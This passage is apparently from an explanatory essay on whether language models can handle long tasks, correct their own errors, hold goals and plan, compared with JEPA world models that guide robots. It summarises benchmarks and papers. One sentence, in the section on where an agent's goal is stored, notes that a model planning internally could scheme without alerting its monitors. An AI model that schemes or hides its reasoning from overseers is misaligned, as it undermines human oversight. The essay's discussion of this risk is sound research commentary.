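Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in other ways too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a task in which every step is trivial and the model needs no plan or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words, then supplied the words a few at a time, and the model had to keep a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings it to −39.

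They also solved LeCun's formula for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this gives 69 steps, as before. For p = 0.999 it gives 693. Accuracy on single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long. The mathematics LeCun uses to predict failure is therefore also a reason to keep improving LLMs, provided that the error rate keeps falling.

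The experiments showed that the error rate rose as the models went on. When they had to answer without reasoning first, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is higher than the model's error rate on the first step.

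Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy, the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they set the share of errors in the record of earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free record, but they also did worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network trained to continue text plausibly, because a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

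Errors are therefore not independent. Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it makes it harder for the model to recover but doesn't change the chance of a flawless answer.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one. Accuracy here means adding the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Reasoning therefore stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but the experiment did not test whether it repaired the old ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the models may rely less on earlier turns because the software deletes their old reasoning.

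Cheaper remedies worked less well:

- Asking models to check their earlier answers used up the space available for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes during the check.
- Taking a majority vote among several parallel answers helped only slightly. Arbuzov and colleagues had cited a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on school mathematics problems as evidence that errors vary from one attempt to the next, but voting seems to be much less useful for a long chain of simple steps.
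- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but it would fail on a task that depends on an early detail.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, could do no more than six. The last column of the table below shows the error rate that each reasoning model's result would imply if the rate were constant.

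| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are models from 2025, and the task is artificial. A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications and found a similar pattern. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures on each benchmark resembled self-conditioning.

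A newer experiment shows that a single task can have several error rates, which no single value of e would describe. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each one, the model had to number the record, add two integers, and flag any code that had appeared before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the additions stayed roughly level. But its rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from duplicates whose originals were 150 or more records back, which could only occur late in the ledger. The model also wrongly flagged 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first.

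### What if a model can repair its mistakes?

The assumption that errors are permanent makes the most difference to the result. Miranda suggests replacing it with a system that can be in one of two states, on track or off track. Suppose that a system on track goes wrong with probability e = 0.01 at each step, and a system off track recovers with probability r = 0.2. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after n steps is

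P(on track) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

This is 99% after one step and 95.7% after ten. It then levels off at 0.2/0.21, or 95.2%, however long the task is.

The 95% figure includes sequences that contain mistakes. Over 1,000 steps, the system makes about ten mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is still 0.004%. The 95% matters for a program that only has to pass its tests at the end, but a customer making a series of bank transfers might care more about the 0.004%.

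The result is as sensitive to the repair rate as to the error rate. If the repair rate r falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the system is on track only 67% of the time in the long run, and if it falls to 0.002, only 17%. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one mistake in a hundred is like this, the chance of avoiding them all falls to half after roughly 7,000 steps. LeCun's formula still applies to these mistakes, but they make failure likely only in much longer tasks than his argument implies.

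*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that the problem is structural because a model cannot take back a token once it has written it, so an early error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. This is true of the basic generation loop, but a model can still correct the error in later text and continue from there. Researchers can measure whether it does so reliably.

Serval measured it by adding 10 to the model's count partway through the ledger. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and had not recovered 20 steps later. When the software put the true count before each new record, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The reminder therefore raised the repair rate from about zero to at least a half. The model was small and could not reason before it answered, so its failure to recover on its own is weak evidence about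 reasoning models.

### Can models find their own mistakes?

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models by planting errors in their work. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. A second model then altered the text, for instance by moving a decimal point or replacing a multiplication with a division, and the first model continued from the altered version. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal $10 an hour for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5 and got $15. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gave 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate to $12.

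On a set of school word problems, the three smallest models solved around 90% without a planted error and 9% to 12% with one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% to 43%. R1, a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning to reason, fell only from 96% to 89%. The assumption that errors are permanent is therefore nearly right for the smallest models but badly wrong for R1.

Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that the difference can be very large. They took their method from self-driving cars. In an earlier project, engineers trained a driving system only on examples of correct driving, and on the road it drifted until the car straddled the lane boundary. The engineers fixed this by shifting the camera's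 position at random during training and teaching the system to steer back.

Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent on three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into a fifth of the worked training solutions and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. This training improved accuracy in multiplication by less than 5%. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10% for two of the models and did not improve for the third.

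The models had learned to recognise the inserted errors but often missed natural ones. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors, but only 8% of those that a version of the same model had made on its own. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time.

The inserted errors looked realistic. In multiplication, the program that generated them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural mistakes. But it could not reproduce the connection between a mistake and the problem that led the model to make it. If something about a particular problem leads the model to a wrong digit, the same thing may well mislead it when it checks the answer.

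This helps explain why reinforcement learning has been more successful. An older objection to LLMs was that teaching them to recover from mistakes would require an enormous collection of their own mistakes, with corrections, that nobody would write. In reinforcement learning, the model produces these examples itself by attempting problems, and training favours attempts that recover and reach the right result. Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, although they tested only small models on toy tasks and did not train any with reinforcement learning for comparison.

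Models still correct their errors more dependably with outside feedback than by their own judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback. A compiler or a proof checker can supply this feedback, as Serval's reminder did. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between LLMs with and without a verifier, not between LLMs and the energy-based models LeCun prefers.

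### Do long tasks still fail?

In recent benchmarks, performance drops sharply as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes.

*LongCoT* is probably stronger evidence, because its designers chose steps that leading models can handle individually. Its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic each take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. *LEAD* (2026) also found that accuracy on puzzles falls rapidly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is simple. It concludes that larger models make fewer errors per step but that this alone does not stop errors from compounding,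 and that models need to break long tasks into parts to remain stable.

These results show that self-correction hasn't solved the problem, but they don't show that success decays exponentially. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a constant failure rate per minute would put success at 150 minutes below 1%, even if every task in the shorter group had taken the full 45 minutes. A ceiling of 10% is compatible with that, but also with a much slower decline. Longer office tasks may also contain harder steps. Developers have since replaced all the models named here, so the scores are not a limit on what current models can do.

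*Odysseys* (2026) provides evidence that errors do not simply pile up. Its long web-browsing tasks normally stop after 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 44.5% of a difficult subset within that limit and on 76.5% when the limit was raised to 200 steps, and it made progress about as efficiently as before. If errors had been piling up without repair, the additional steps would have helped much less.

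Some of the remaining failures had little to do with accumulated error. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, the agent spent 140 steps comparing one hotel's rates across every weekend in May and never wrote the plan. This mistake is better described as a bad decision about how to use the available time than as a wrong token.

The evaluation group METR has also found that the length of tasks models can complete has grown quickly over successive generations. This growth is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' formula if errors per step keep falling, and with the two-state model if models get better at repairing their errors.

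### World models accumulate errors too

If accumulating error were enough to rule out LLMs, it would also count against LeCun's alternative. In the example of the robot that drifted a metre off in 50 steps, the world model added 2 centimetres of error at each step, and old errors neither grew nor faded. If each step also multiplied the existing error by 1.1, the prediction would be 23 metres off after 50 steps. If each step multiplied it by 0.9, the error would never exceed 20 centimetres. This factor plays a similar role to the repair rate in an LLM.

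People who build JEPA world models also try to fix this problem. Zhang and colleagues, LeCun among them, rely on the upper levels of their model, which predict in longer steps. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Half of the training loss comes from predicting the next latent state when the model has the true earlier ones. For the other half, the model receives only the first few true states and continues from its own predictions. This teaches it to cope with its own errors, because it trains on what it produces, as in reinforcement learning for LLMs. The model also uses only the last eight time steps, so a long prediction never requires more history than it saw in training.

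The problem also occurs outside JEPAs. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports it in models that generate video, and argues that more training data alone does not solve it. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment much like Serval's, with a language model as the world model. The researchers inserted a false fact into the model's description of the current state. The false fact persisted when the model used each predicted state to make the next prediction, but its effect faded when the model reasoned its way to a later state without feeding predictions back in.

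*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies for accumulating errors, including planning at several timescales and regularly returning to observed evidence. It concludes that several are useful but none eliminates the problem.

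## Can a language model already be directed toward a goal?

Even an LLM that repaired all its mistakes would not satisfy LeCun or Richard Sutton. LeCun objects to how LLM agents choose actions. In his Brown slides, he calls this "action prediction" and writes that it involves "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He was a little more careful in the lecture itself, where, according to Brown University, he said that "almost none" of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that this might be dangerous.

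Sutton objects that LLMs have no goal. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens does not influence which ones arrive. He is right about the first stage of training, where the text is fixed in advance. The model can lower its loss by predicting better, but its predictions do not change which word comes next.

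A system could have one of these faults without the other. For example, a thermostat has a goal of sorts but doesn't predict anything, while a weather model makes many predictions and has no goal.

### How a goal gets into a language model

The most direct way to give an LLM a goal is to write it in the prompt. In the formula for P(x₁, …, xₙ | c), the goal is part of c and changes which answers are probable. An agent also has to keep its goal over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as an LLM plus a harness, a program that assembles the prompts, runs the tools and calls the model again with the results. The harness can put "fix the failing test" in every prompt, so the agent keeps its goal even though the network retains nothing between calls.

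Instructions work reliably only after further training. A network that has learned only to predict text might continue a question with a second question, as in a list of exam questions. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

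If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable, so the LLM tends to write what the raters would have approved of. This tendency is closer to a goal than next-token prediction is, but nobody can state it precisely.

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, thinks such training is too limited. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe without anyone having baked and tasted the cake. Silver and Sutton want more rewards based on what happens when an answer is used, which they call grounded rewards, such as exam results for a language tutor. They argue that a model trained on prior judgements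 cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. According to the blogger rustj in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated in an April 2026 interview with WIRED that human data limits LLMs.

The limit is probably looser than they suggest, since people can often recognise a good solution they could not have found. It matters most when raters can't tell whether a solution is good, as with health advice whose effects take months to appear.

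### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, describe a common version that compares several answers to the same problem. If the problem is 17 × 24, one training step might go like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes eight answers. They differ because the program that picks each token does so partly at random.
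2. **Check.** Another program compares each result with 408. The two correct answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.
3. **Compare.** The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.
4. **Adjust.** The training program changes the network's parameters to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much one step can change.

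If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all eight had been correct, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Deng, Hou and colleagues therefore trained on questions that models solved only some of the time (*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, 2026).

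The method is crude, because every token in a correct answer gets the same advantage, including tokens from mistakes the model later corrected. But it meets Sutton's test for having a goal. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning "there is a right thing to say", which is whatever earns the reward. When Patel pointed to models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton accepted that they are "in some way given that goal" of finding a proof. But he maintained that mathematics is a special case, because in the physical world an agent has to learn what its actions do.

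Sutton is more positive about LLMs in his essay with Silver than in the interview. Silver and Sutton write that the move to learning from experience may already have begun with LLMs. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Sutton also complains that an LLM stops learning when its developers release it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he says that "the weights never change" while people use the model. Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, mentions an exception, a code-completion model whose makers update it with data from its users. This may well be a serious limitation, but it is separate from whether an LLM can pursue a goal, since a chess program that has stopped learning still plays to win.

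### What extra computation adds at run time

After training, the program that checked the answers is usually no longer available, but a user can still get better results by using more computation on each question.

One way to direct a language model toward a goal is to let it reason for longer before it answers. Silver and Sutton point out that an LLM can add tokens to its own context and so, in principle, carry out any algorithm. That includes listing several plans and working out where each would lead.

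Another way is to ask the same question many times. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did this with a model of 2 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model was correct in 29.5% of attempts, and it solved 60% of the problems at least once in 30 attempts. About half of its attempts at those problems were correct. If its chance of success had been 29.5% on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them within 30 attempts. So repetition must have helped with some problems but not with the other 40%.

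The 60% is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. With an external checker, the system begins to resemble LeCun's planner, since the model proposes attempts and the checker scores them. A program that checks plans even contains a world model, though a hand-written one, because it has to work out what each action would do. The main difference is that a planner uses the scores of earlier proposals to find better ones, whereas plain repeated sampling draws from the same distribution each time.

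In the planner's formula, the goal has its own term, the task cost. Deng and colleagues give a formula for an LLM agent that has no such term. In slightly simplified form, an agent in state s draws an action a from

P(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) × P(a | s, z)

where z is the reasoning text and the sum runs over every text the model might write. The reasoning might predict the consequences of an action, or it might not. The goal is somewhere in the text that makes up s, and the trained parameters determine what effect it has.

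### Do language models plan inside the network?

An LLM might also plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write a suitable lead-up. The second condition excludes many cases in which a model represents a later word. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whether or not it did.

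In the simplest test, a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that follows. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", it must choose "an" first. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between got better with size.

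Hanna and Ameisen then broke the networks' activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. They found that features for words like "accountant" were active before the article and helped cause the models to choose "an". Switching these features off made the models miss more of the "an" cases, and multiplying their activity by five greatly improved the results in cases where a model had failed.

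Longer plans were rare. When the models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. They often represented a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", that model had a feature for "rabbit" active before it wrote a second line about a rabbit's hunger. When the researchers changed the feature, both the rhyme and the words before it changed.

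*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that researchers can detect in a network from information that the network uses. It also cites evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. So LLMs do some planning internally, but the causal evidence comes mostly from small models and covers planning a few words ahead.

### Planning when the rules are known

Models that reason in text can produce far longer plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested LLMs on 360 new problems from eight domains, including stacking blocks, pushing crates and delivering packages. Each problem used a formal language to specify the starting state, the goal and the exact effects of every action. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools,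 and a validation program checked every plan. The paper also tested conventional planning programs on the same problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

They also replaced every name with a random string, so that the model could no longer use words like "drive" or "truck" as hints. This change does not affect a conventional planner.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
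|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (common conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure despite the scrambled names, so it might have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But scrambling the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the other four, which suggests that recognising the domains did not help much.

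Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In block-stacking, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the target arrangement from scratch, which works but wastes moves. That looks more like applying a known method than searching. Conventional planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they typically need only seconds on a single processor core.

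Some models no longer need a conventional planning program to solve the problems in PlanBench, an older and easier set. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with models that translate the problem for a planning program. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, while GPT-5 mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6% with the program.

The claim that LLMs cannot plan is no longer credible. Sutton could reply that all these problems came with a complete list of what each action does. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said that games and mathematics are easier for this reason, and that the field has "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model". The latter claim is too strong, because LeCun's collaborators have built such systems, and Sutton's essay with Silver cites a program that mastered Atari games and chess this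 way. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.

### Can a language model keep track of a changing situation?

To plan, a system must be able to predict how its actions will change the world. Patel thinks LLMs must have learned a world model in order to predict so much text. Sutton answers that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He argues that if an LLM forecasts a user's reply and the user says something else, the model is not surprised and does not change. This is doubtful within a conversation, because an LLM can revise its approach in response to the unexpected reply, though its parameters stay the same.

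In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on a game they had invented, so that no model could have read about it. The game starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. On each turn, a player doubles or halves one number, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, tries to reduce the row to a single number, while the other, the Amplifier, tries to push the total above 20. If neither has succeeded by move 15, the Shrinker wins when fewer than three numbers are left.

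An LLM translated the written rules of a game into a Python simulator, and a small reinforcement learning agent trained in it for 30,000 games. The agent then played GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79% of the games, the LLMs won 11%, and the rest ended in illegal moves. The LLMs lost track of the total and tried to change numbers that had disappeared, even though every prompt showed the current row.

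The comparison favours the agent, which had thousands of games of practice while the LLMs had none. But the LLMs also did much worse than a simple hand-written player that looked only one move ahead. Playing as the Amplifier, that player beat the trained agent in all 1,000 games, while the LLMs won only 10% to 16% of their games in that role. The LLMs' problem was elementary mistakes with five small numbers, rather than a lack of deep planning.

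All three models are old, and Alaswad and colleagues say the experiment does not establish a general limit. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on the planning problems suggests that newer models would do much better. The experiment also suggests a workaround, since an LLM that tracks a game poorly may still be able to write a program that tracks it perfectly.

### Agents that predict outcomes before acting

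Researchers have built LLM agents that predict the consequences of their actions, which LeCun says such agents can't do. WorldCoder has an LLM write its world model as code, much like the simulator for the number game. WebDreamer, an agent that uses websites, has an LLM simulate how a site would respond to an action. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that a separate simulator improves decisions but takes extra computation and may not match the agent that relies on it.

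The researchers trained a single model both to act and to forecast the results of its actions. Before each action, it writes a short forecast of what will happen if it follows its plan, including a probability q that the plan will succeed. The researchers first added such forecasts to a large body of examples of agents at work, then taught the model a fixed format for them, and finally used reinforcement learning. Part of the reward depends on whether the forecast events occur. Another part is 1 − (1 − q)² if the agent succeeds and −q² if it fails. An agent that gives its plan an 80% chance of success therefore gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, which discourages overconfidence.

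The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, for search questions and for AIME problems.

| Training | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Forecast format only | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts in the early examples only | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Both | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| Both, with rewards for accurate forecasts | 50.6 | 29.5 |

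A model that learned only the format tended to write plausible forecasts that had little to do with what happened next. Seeing forecasts in the early examples did not help either unless the model also wrote its own. The complete method improved performance by 4.5 percentage points on search and 1.5 on mathematics. These gains are modest for a small model, and larger models may already have learned some of the same skill. The agent also forecasts the results of one plan at a time, while LeCun's planner searches systematically among alternatives.

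Deng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans as a series of actions and predicted states, and to decide at each turn whether to plan. It averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times as large, scored 73.2% with the same tools. The clearest gain was in efficiency, as another model of similar size scored 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens.

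Predicting states contributed little to accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the predicted states and actions with unstructured text lowered the score only from 66.6% to 65.2%, while removing the model's free-form reasoning lowered it to 46.8%. The free-form reasoning may already contain much of the useful prediction, in which case the formal structure adds little. Deng and colleagues did not separately measure how often the predicted states came true. Reinforcement learning lengthened the plans, but the model still planned only one step ahead in about 70% of turns.

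### Where the goal is stored

LeCun is wrong that LLM agents have no way to predict the effects of their actions, but he could fairly say that nothing in their design makes them do so. Sutton's claim that LLMs have no goal does not hold for models that have learned from rewards. The stronger complaint is that training determines an LLM's goal in a form that its user cannot inspect.

Suppose an LLM agent controlled the robot in the factory yard and had instructions to deliver the parcel quickly and avoid risks near forklifts. The user can read those instructions, but the agent has no counterpart to w, the planner's weight on the guardrail cost. How much delay the agent will accept to avoid a given risk depends on its training, and the user can find out only by trying different cases. The agent's written reasoning may help, but it may be incomplete. Hanna and Ameisen studied unwritten planning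 partly because a model that plans this way could scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring it.

Planners have some of the same problem. The yard planner's weight is easy to read, but its estimate of the collision risk comes from a trained network, and its task cost might too. Silver and Sutton suggest a compromise in which a network turns the user's request into a reward based on things the agent can measure. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then check which measurements count and correct the reward when it led to bad results, though the network that chose the measurements would itself be trained.

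## What have goal-guided world models done so far?

Planners that work on the same principle as the imaginary parcel robot in the factory yard now exist. Since 2025, LeCun's collaborators and former colleagues at Meta have used JEPA world models to move real robot arms over a tabletop and simulated robots through kitchens and mazes, with the goal given as an image in each case.

### A robot arm in two unfamiliar laboratories

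Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* in two stages. First, an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent states of hidden patches. Such video shows how objects move, but it doesn't include the commands that would make a robot move them. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot, that people controlled remotely. The video came from DROID, a public dataset, and included failed attempts. The researchers didn't tell the model which attempts had failed or what the operators had been trying to do.

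Assran and colleagues ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with one uncalibrated camera and no further training. In three reaching tests, the robot's hand always got to within 4 cm of its target. The arm also grasped objects, moved while holding them, and put them down somewhere else. The researchers ran ten trials of each of these tasks, varying details such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose.

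The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo imitates recorded robot actions and had learned from more than a million robot trajectories before the researchers trained it further on DROID. Cosmos is a video generator with 7 billion parameters, which they adapted to predict the results of robot actions and then used for planning. All three systems did well at reaching, and V-JEPA 2 had the highest success rate on the harder tasks. The win over Cosmos is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

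When the task was to move an object to a new place, the researchers gave the planner three images, which showed the hand gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the finished arrangement. The planner worked toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The researchers had therefore already broken the task into parts, a job LeCun wants the upper levels of a planning hierarchy to do.

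The learned cost was also only roughly right. When the researchers mapped it for one reaching task, its lowest point was in the correct direction but at about half the correct distance. An arm that replans after every action can still reach its target in several moves. Replanning helps less when a single action has to be accurate, and the arm sometimes failed to grasp a cup because its fingers missed the rim.

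### A small model trained from pixels

In simple simulations, at least, a planner can work without an encoder trained on a million hours of video. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw images. The whole model has 15 million parameters and takes a few hours to train on one graphics processor. It uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, so researchers have only one weight to tune, compared with six for PLDM, an earlier model of this kind.

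The tests covered four simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target position, travelling between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and moving a cube with a robot arm. On block-pushing, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, which plans with a frozen encoder trained on about 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel with the cube, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better in the two rooms, the simplest of the four environments. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused LeWorldModel's weaker result there, because it spreads the latent states over many dimensions when very little in the two rooms varies.

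LeWorldModel improved on DINO-WM more in speed than in success. It represents each image with about 200 times fewer tokens and planned up to 48 times faster, finishing a plan in under a second.

To test whether the model had learned any physics, the researchers also showed it sequences in which an object suddenly jumped to a random place. Its prediction error rose sharply in all three environments. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The model had apparently learned that objects move continuously, and it was less sensitive to changes in their appearance. But when the researchers turned its predictions back into pictures, fine details such as the angle of the robot's hand were not always right. Maes and colleagues add that the model can plan only over short horizons and needs recordings that cover its environment well.

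### Does a larger world model plan better?

LLMs attracted heavy investment partly because their errors fall predictably as developers spend more on training. In October 2026, Zholus and colleagues reported a similar pattern for robot world models. They did the work on their system, RoboJEPA, at Meta, though a newsletter credited it to AMI Labs.

Researchers trained eight JEPA predictors, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The 8-billion-parameter model is the largest JEPA predictor to date. The datasets contain 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. All eight share one frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1.

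The choice of encoder mattered a great deal. With the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, predictors above a certain size often collapsed, and adding data often made training unstable. Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 solved both problems, even though it scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%). It is much better at outlining objects and estimating depth, and Zholus and colleagues suspect that a robot planner needs this kind of detail most. If they are right, scores on physics tests are a poor guide to which encoder will be useful on a robot.

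To measure the predictors, the researchers took scenes that were not in the training data and had each model predict nine steps ahead. The error L is the average distance between the predicted latent states and the actual ones. The lowest error that any model size achieved with a training budget of C arithmetic operations followed this formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain however much computation went into training on the same data with the same method. The rest of the formula is the error that more computation can remove. A sets its overall size, and α and γ determine how fast it shrinks. If γ were zero, this would be an ordinary power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the removable error. A positive γ makes that fraction grow with each increase. With the values for real-robot recordings, going from 10²⁰ to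 10²¹ operations leaves 54% of the removable error, the next tenfold increase leaves 42% of what remained, and the one after that leaves 33%.

Little removable error is left, although those returns look excellent. For real-robot recordings, the formula gives a total error of about 0.23 at 10²² operations, and 0.218 of that is the floor. The largest training run used almost ten times as many operations. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to the limit set by their data, and that further progress will probably need more varied robot recordings, which are scarce.

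The formula also predicted the errors of larger models. When the researchers fitted it to models of up to 2 billion parameters, its predictions for the 4-billion and 8-billion models were off by an average of 0.0006 on real recordings and 0.0014 in simulation, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for an ordinary power law. However, they chose it from four formulas because it best predicted the two large models, so those models were not a completely independent test.

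Lower prediction error did lead to better planning. In simulated kitchens that the models had not seen, new abilities appeared at roughly these amounts of training computation:

- **10²⁰ operations:** moving the hand to a target
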